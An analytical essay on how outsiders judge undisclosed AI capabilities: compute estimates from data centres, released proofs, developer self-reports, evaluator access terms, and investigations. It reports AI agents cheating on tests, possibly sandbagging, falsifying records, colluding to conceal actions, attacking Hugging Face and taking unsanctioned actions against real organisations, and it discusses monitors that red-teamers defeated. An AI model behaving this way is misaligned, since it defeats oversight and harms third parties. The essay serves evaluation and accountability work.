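Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling that are hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the largest sites with satellite images, permits, company statements and sometimes drone or thermal images. When its analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise they often infer the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, shared by Amazon and Anthropic, as the largest as of November. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego.

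An outsider can use this figure to estimate the most computation the site could put into one training run. The calculation below assumes a 90-day run and counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

1. A data file on the website of Globaia, which links to Epoch's directory, lists an xAI site in Atlanta at 11,470 for computing and 17.3 for power. The file gives no units, but the numbers fit H100-equivalents and megawatts. That makes about 663 H100-equivalents per megawatt.
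2. At the same ratio, New Carlisle would have 1,037 × 663, or about 690,000 H100-equivalents.
3. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The whole site could therefore perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second.
4. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run could use at most about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations.

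The calculation fits on one line:

training limit = power × chips per megawatt × operations per second per chip × seconds

The table changes the assumptions, as Carter did with his laser satellites.

| Change | Operations in the run |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| The site has 1.4 times the estimated power | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Its chips do twice as much per megawatt | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Both of these | 3.0 × 10²⁸ |
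| The chips average a third of their maximum speed | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The run uses a quarter of the site | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The factor of 1.4 is Epoch AI's own margin, and about one in five of its power estimates falls outside it. Doubling the efficiency is reasonable because chips have improved. According to Epoch, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. That trend would put the largest site at about 1.3 million H100s by November 2026, roughly twice the figure in step 2. An assessor who wants a safe upper limit should therefore use 3 × 10²⁸ operations and treat even that as approximate.

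The actual training run could be far smaller. A site does not always operate at full power, and its computers can be used to train several models at once or to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre even if no network connects them.

A developer could also exceed the limit by training for longer or by combining several sites. Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. It had looked hardest for the largest sites, so most of the uncounted capacity is probably in smaller ones.

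### Why computation does not determine skill

Carter could calculate the width of a laser beam from its wavelength and the size of its mirror because the laws of optics connect them. The biggest weakness in the comparison with secret weapons is that no physical law connects 10²⁸ training operations to a model's ability to prove a theorem or design an experiment. An assessor can find the generic properties of AI training, such as its need for chips and electricity, but these limit only the inputs to training.

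The performance gap is also much less informative for AI. An assessor can compare the computation behind two models, but nobody can derive how much a given skill requires. Better training methods can lower the requirement without any change that satellite photographs would show. If they halved it every year, for example, a developer with a fixed number of chips could in two years match a model that today would take four times the computation those chips can supply. A trained model can also do better on a hard problem if its developer lets it work for longer.

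An observer might learn little from watching a building, as events at OpenAI in August 2026 show. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the workloads OpenAI examined, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI said the increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing in those workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Power use would therefore barely have changed, even though researchers had abruptly changed which models they were working on.

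Power estimates are more useful for narrower questions. They can show that a developer has enough computing to repeat a training run whose size is public, or that two competitors have similar resources. They can also cast doubt on a claim to have trained a very large model at a small site.

Spending is a less precise guide. Quartz reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, 84 percent more than in 2024. The increase is good evidence that they expected demand for computing to grow, but the total does not separate AI from their other business, or training models from running them for customers. Ownership can also mislead. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user, so an analyst who assumed that the owner was using the chips would credit them to the wrong developer.

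Hiring can reveal what a developer intends to work on. A laboratory that advertises for many biologists probably plans to do biology, though the adverts cannot show whether any of its models are good at it. Changes in staff size are harder to interpret. A laboratory that hires fewer programmers may be short of money, or its AI agents may be writing more of the code.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

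A mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, so proofs are some of the best outside evidence about an undisclosed model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts of results from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

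OpenAI also translated many proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal statement of a problem. People still have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem, and whether the result is new or important.

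Outside scrutiny soon led to corrections. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is about 2 percent of the collection, but it is not an error rate for the whole collection because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the manuscripts.

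Outsiders also cannot calculate the model's success rate from the collection. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9 percent, but a family may not correspond to one problem. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The problems without published results could include failures, uninteresting successes and questions that have no answer in the form OpenAI asked them.

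Earlier, in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten results from a version of Astra that the company had not yet released, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If the model had solved one problem in ten, each solution would really have cost up to $20,000.

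Outsiders can avoid this difficulty by choosing the problems themselves. In February, mathematicians set ten research problems, called First Proof, whose answers they had not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten, so readers knew how many it had tried. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, human prompting in the first attempts broke the challenge's rules. The prompting also made it harder to tell how much the model had done alone.

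Human help is the hardest thing to detect from a finished proof. Nearly all the October results came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If so, people contributed little to most of them. But a prompt that contains the key idea of a proof makes the model's task much easier, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose both.

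This problem led to a public dispute over the proof OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to settle a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been working on related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster claimed that news of their result had reached OpenAI before its system developed the proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the proof followed a similar method but denied that their work had influenced it. Checking the proof cannot show whether it did. If somebody supplied the idea, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find such ideas.

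It was also worth waiting for the proof itself. OpenAI first announced the result on a press call, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published version made a narrower claim than the announcement.

A checked result puts a lower limit on what a developer can do with its model and whatever help it used. That limit applies to mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and a model that is excellent at proofs may be much worse at choosing which AI experiment to run, where a bad choice can take weeks to detect.

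### Measures that developers publish about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks, standard tests for AI models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence from companies like Anthropic is needed. This is a version of the argument from secret knowledge, and it is partly right. Outsiders can see how often a company releases better models, but not how much of the improvement came from AI agents rather than extra chips or staff.

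In September 2026 Anthropic tried to supply some of that evidence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The figure that attracted the most attention was the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude, its AI model, "leads", which rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent.

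That percentage depends on the definition of "leads". Anthropic used a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the 26 percent refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, a figure that includes tasks in which people closely directed the AI. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

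The measurement used Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot see. Even with accurate records, the percentage of work led by AI could mislead. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that measures like this ignore how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people at a laboratory do 100 units of work, and agents add 35 units of small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. AI leads 35 of the 135 units, or 26 percent, although it has replaced no human work. The percentage would be the same whether the extra experiments were valuable or nearly useless.

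When staff are asked how much faster they work, their answers may be less accurate than they believe. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites research on how hard it is to avoid this problem in such surveys.

Anthropic's figures on oversight need similar care. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before it took effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions in August, so the monitor must have blocked at least 21,000. A low block rate could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor missed many bad actions. To tell which, someone would have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor caught.

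Developers also have reasons to publish flattering or alarming numbers. Evidence of rapid automation may impress investors, and it supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Low numbers might discourage regulators. Because these motives could bias the figures in either direction, an assessor cannot correct the figures simply by lowering them.

A regular series of measurements would be more informative than a single figure, provided the company keeps the same definition. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss as a small error in the ratings, though a change in how staff record their work could explain some of it. The 26 percent figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, because Anthropic measured a share of work and OpenAI measured running time. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access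 to its internal data. An early check of this kind, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### Judging another state's AI projects

A government that wants to assess a rival's AI projects can start with the same physical traces. Epoch's analysts already do some of this in public, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what can be learned from Huawei's Horinger data centre about China's shortage of computing power. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on permits and company disclosures as well as satellite images, and a state can withhold the permits and disclosures for a secret site. An intelligence service may be able to replace them with information from agents, intercepted messages or records of chip sales.

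Outsiders can reverse the earlier calculation to estimate how large a hidden project would have to be. Suppose a state wants to perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and its chips average a third of their maximum speed. It would need about 195,000 H100-equivalents and, at the Atlanta site's efficiency, about 290 megawatts. A site that large would be hard to hide from satellites.

The state could make it less conspicuous in several ways:

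- If it trained the model over a year instead of 90 days, it would need only about 72 megawatts. That is below the threshold of roughly 100 megawatts that Epoch uses for American sites, though Epoch uses a lower one abroad.
- If it divided the 290 megawatts among 30 sites, each would need less than 10. Communication between the sites would slow the training, so it would probably need more chips in total.
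- It could use part of an ordinary commercial data centre, in which case there would be no secret building to find.

Hidden AI projects still need chips, so analysts can estimate how large a country's projects could be by tracking how many chips it makes or imports, even if they cannot find the sites. This upper limit will be loose for a country with a large AI industry, because a secret project would need only a small share of its chips.

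Finding a site would not show what the state was doing there. At Semipalatinsk, American analysts could see the buildings but disagreed about their purpose. A data centre is more ambiguous because the same chips can train a chatbot, a weather model or a system for breaking into computer networks, and the operators can switch between them without altering the building. To tell these uses apart, an intelligence service would need evidence from the software or its effects, such as a copy of the model, a source among the staff, or an attack that it could trace to the system.

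A state might also steal a finished model instead of training one. Unlike a stolen missile design, which still has to be built, a copied model is ready to run. The state would need chips to use it widely, though often far fewer than the developer used to train it. An estimate based on the state's training capacity would then greatly understate its AI capabilities.

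## Judging undisclosed AI capabilities with a developer's cooperation

From satellite photographs and published proofs, an outsider can only guess at most of what an undisclosed model can do. A developer can remove much of the guesswork by letting the outsider run the model. For secret weapons, the right to test was the highest level of access, above reading all the documents. AI evaluators often get access in a different order, and may run a model while knowing little about how it was trained, what the developer's own staff have found, or whether the developer has a better model.

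### Five kinds of access

Developers can offer five main kinds of access, separately or together.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The ability to send prompts and read the answers | How the model performs on tasks the evaluator chooses |
| Versions without safeguards | The same model with its refusals and filters removed | What it could do for somebody who got past the safeguards |
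| Reasoning records | The text a model writes while working out an answer, which developers often hide from customers | Whether it solved a task, cheated, or suspected a test |
| Model internals | The weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activity inside the model as it runs | How it reaches an answer, and what further training brings out |
| Documents and staff | Internal test results, training details, incident records and interviews | What the developer already knows, and where to look next |

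*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries give concrete evidence about the system. An evaluator can write new prompts and repeat them without knowing how the model works internally. Query access also carries fewer risks for the developer than stronger access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving evaluators more than black-box access. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and so may miss a dangerous behaviour that depends on a prompt nobody thought of. Someone with the weights can calculate, instead of guessing, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. They can also train the model a little further, which may bring out an ability that ordinary prompts missed.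 Documents about training and internal tests help them choose what to test. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum level of access may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

Since then, evaluators have gained a good deal of access to documents. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the company's work. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report and sample data from earlier tests (METR, 2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed the full text of a similar report on the model Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). For its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR asked the company more than two dozen questions and got answers.

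Evaluators have also begun to test models that developers use only internally, whereas a test before release normally covers only the model about to be sold. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning records. According to METR's own account, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

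Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, went further and proposed rigorous outside assessment of developers' own safety and security practices. A model's test scores cannot show whether its developer monitors it properly or protects it from theft.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final version, a second version without safeguards, the raw reasoning records, a guide to setting up its coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the models through an interface to OpenAI's computers, so it had to trust that OpenAI had connected the right models.

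METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time that skilled people need for the same task. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR set more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

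success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

When the task length equals the time horizon, the ratio is 1 and the success rate is one half.

The difficulty was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore had to decide how to score the cheating, and got three very different results:

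| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

An example with invented numbers shows how scoring can matter this much. Suppose a model honestly completes 55 percent of eight-hour tasks and cheats on another 35 percent, and the slope is 0.6. If cheating counts as failure, the formula gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. If it counts as success, the success rate rises to 90 percent and the time horizon to about 310 hours. The model has attempted nothing longer than eight hours, so the larger figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks.

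After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence, but the scores came from the developer, and a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it.

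METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. Monitoring that catches ordinary cheating may also catch worse behaviour. A better-behaved successor would be harder to interpret, since it might have learned to hide its cheating. METR said no ordinary test before release could settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

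OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Lucas Sato of METR has said that OpenAI's review of an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5, removed material including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from reasoning records. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

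### Cyber tests by the British government

Some evaluators work for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has tested models before release since 2024. In spring 2026 it published an assessment of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could attack computer systems.

The institute gave the model 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as breaking encryption and finding flaws in software. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 percent. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is large, but its lead of less than three points over Mythos Preview is weak evidence that it is the better model.

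AISI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could carry out many steps in sequence in simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step break-in at a company that would take an expert about 20 hours by hand. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Digital Today reported that no model completed another simulation, an attack on industrial control systems. It added that results from a controlled research setting do not directly show how the public version of GPT-5.5 performs.

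In a test published in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in supply-chain attacks without approval more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks corrupt software that others rely on.

An evaluator who can test only the public version of a model might miss how it responds to some attacks, because the developer's filters might block them. Results from a version without filters are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, but they better reflect what might happen inside a laboratory, where developers sometimes switch the filters off for their own tests.

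### What a failed test leaves open

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the evaluator wrote poor instructions, left out a useful tool, allowed too few attempts or stopped the model too early. Unless the evaluator can rule out these problems with the test, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

METR demonstrated the problem on an older model, GPT-4o, in 2024. Its staff reviewed about 150 failures and estimated that around half looked fixable by general improvements, such as further training or better software around the model. They then took ten attempts that the test had counted as failures, in which the model had abruptly reached a conclusion that the evidence did not support. When they removed that mistake by hand, the model succeeded in four of the ten. They had chosen a mistake that looked easy to fix,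 so it would be wrong to add 40 percent to other test scores.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use on each task, which most evaluations limit. AISI found that raising the limit changed measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. An evaluator can repeat a test with higher and higher limits, and if the model's score is still rising at the highest one, the test has not measured the most it can do.

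When an attack is easy to repeat, ten failed attempts by an evaluator offer little reassurance. If a model can complete an attack 2 percent of the time, an evaluator who tries ten times has about an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. Reasoning records help evaluators because they may show that a model suspects a test, but the absence of such a remark proves little about whether it does.

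Failure was easier to show than success for missile defence, but the reverse is true in tests of a finished model. One success establishes that the model has an ability, while no number of failures can fully establish that it lacks one. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so evaluators need to read how a model reached its answer before counting it as a success.

A developer that wants to claim a model is too weak to be dangerous can usually offer only a conditional verdict, that the model failed with the tools, budget and number of attempts it was given. The verdict is more convincing if the evaluator used a version without safeguards, got help from the developer's best engineers, and left a wide margin between what the model achieved and what would be dangerous.

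### Six days inside OpenAI

No test can show what a model has already done inside its developer. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigators published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

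| | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Investigation of the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI supplied | Two versions of the model, reasoning records, a set-up guide and answers to questions | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 of their messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers |
| Time allowed | Not stated in METR's summary | Six days on site, over three visits |
| OpenAI's control of the text | Approval of the post | Power to remove non-public information |
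| What stayed out of reach | Deep access to internal systems | The main model, its training details and direct access to OpenAI's data |

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

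About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not rerun the model under different instructions to see what changed, which severely limits any explanation of why the incident happened.

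OpenAI also chose the records. For the first two visits it supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied 1,196 from a broader search. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Checking one set of data against another is a good defence against selection by the owner, but here OpenAI supplied both sets.

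Three investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long records. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reviewing. The investigators saw no specific case of a reviewing agent lying but were not confident they would have caught one. The records themselves were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of them, though every case found was small in scale.

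Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues could say which models had taken part, that the agents had cooperated extensively, and that some had worked on ways to conceal their actions. They could also say that tasks with no legitimate solution had pushed the agents towards cheating, but not whether the same model would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, argued about the terms of the investigation in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Another replied to similar criticism that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice for more data. The first comment went too far, because the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI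 and stated the limits of their access in detail.

But the investigators did depend on the companies' cooperation. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. The assessors of SDI may have made similar small concessions, but they left no record of them.

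### Why developers limit access

Developers have three main reasons for limiting access, which are security, trade secrets and cost.

The security worry is real, because an evaluator may be easier to break into than the developer. In August METR (2026) described two incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords, and they may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left some outputs from non-public models where a software flaw could have exposed them. METR believes nobody took them, but it called both incidents near-misses.

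Testing can also be dangerous itself. AISI disclosed this year that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A developer that shares Amodei's view that recent models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence" may reasonably hesitate to hand over a version without safeguards.

These risks are more serious for some kinds of access than for others. A developer can cancel a stolen key, but thieves who copy the weights can keep using the model indefinitely. Evaluators who need the weights could work on the developer's premises, as the investigators of the July attack did, and take nothing away. METR also keeps sensitive material behind internal barriers, and it hired a head of security after the attacks.

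Trade secrets justify limiting what evaluators publish more than what they see. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the July attack. It let the investigators publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with brackets. They also stated at the front that, except where noted, the redactions contained nothing important to their conclusions. Readers of the physicists' 1987 study were not told that a classification review had changed the figure for a laser's power.

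Readers still have to trust the evaluator who makes a statement like that, so it is most useful when the developer cannot control its wording. In August, OpenAI and the investigators had to agree on how to describe the redactions. If they had not agreed, readers would at least have learned from the notice at the front that something important was missing.

The August investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing services, and OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. Nine OpenAI researchers also gave up time during a crisis. METR accepts free access and computing but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could probably pay for some of the computing, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The time of people who understand the model is harder to replace,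 and a developer racing its competitors will be reluctant to spare it.

An evaluator who dislikes a developer's terms can wait until the developer releases the model and then test it without permission. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It wrote three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models whose developers had published the weights. This protects the evaluator's independence, but it doesn't work for a model that the developer never releases.

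### Pledges, powers and audits

All the assessments described so far required an invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work alongside its staff, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies have hosted outsiders for shorter periods. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and in March reported finding several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week test at OpenAI.

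Unlike a visitor, an evaluator who works inside a company for months can notice a model that nobody offered for testing, follow an incident as it develops, and ask the engineer at the next desk what a record means. In the July case, an embedded evaluator might have seen the main model before OpenAI deactivated it. But embedded evaluators might also come to see the company's problems as its staff do, and a developer that can end the arrangement at any time can still influence what they write.

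The value of the pledges therefore depends on terms that a promise alone does not settle:

- who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them
- whether they can see every internal model or only those on a list
- whether they can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes
- whether they must tell the public if the company cuts off their access

METR has also proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these deeper investigations, or at least review them. One of the critics on LessWrong wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents. The board can start an investigation without permission from the airline,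 which cannot edit the findings.

The European Union has come closest to creating such a power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

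On paper this covers most of the five kinds of access, and the developer does not choose the evaluator. Coverage is weakest for models that a company keeps to itself. The Act applies to models placed on the European market, and its preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an unreleased research model qualifies for this exemption, and the Commission could reply that a model which writes the code for a commercial product is essential to that product. Until this is settled, the Commission's powers are clearest for models that outsiders can already test.

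The US state of Illinois will require audits from 2028. Unlike an investigation, a regular audit takes place even if a company keeps an incident quiet. But an auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own safety policy could approve the company without learning what its best model can do. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the system that auditors would most need to examine may appear at about the same time as the first audits.
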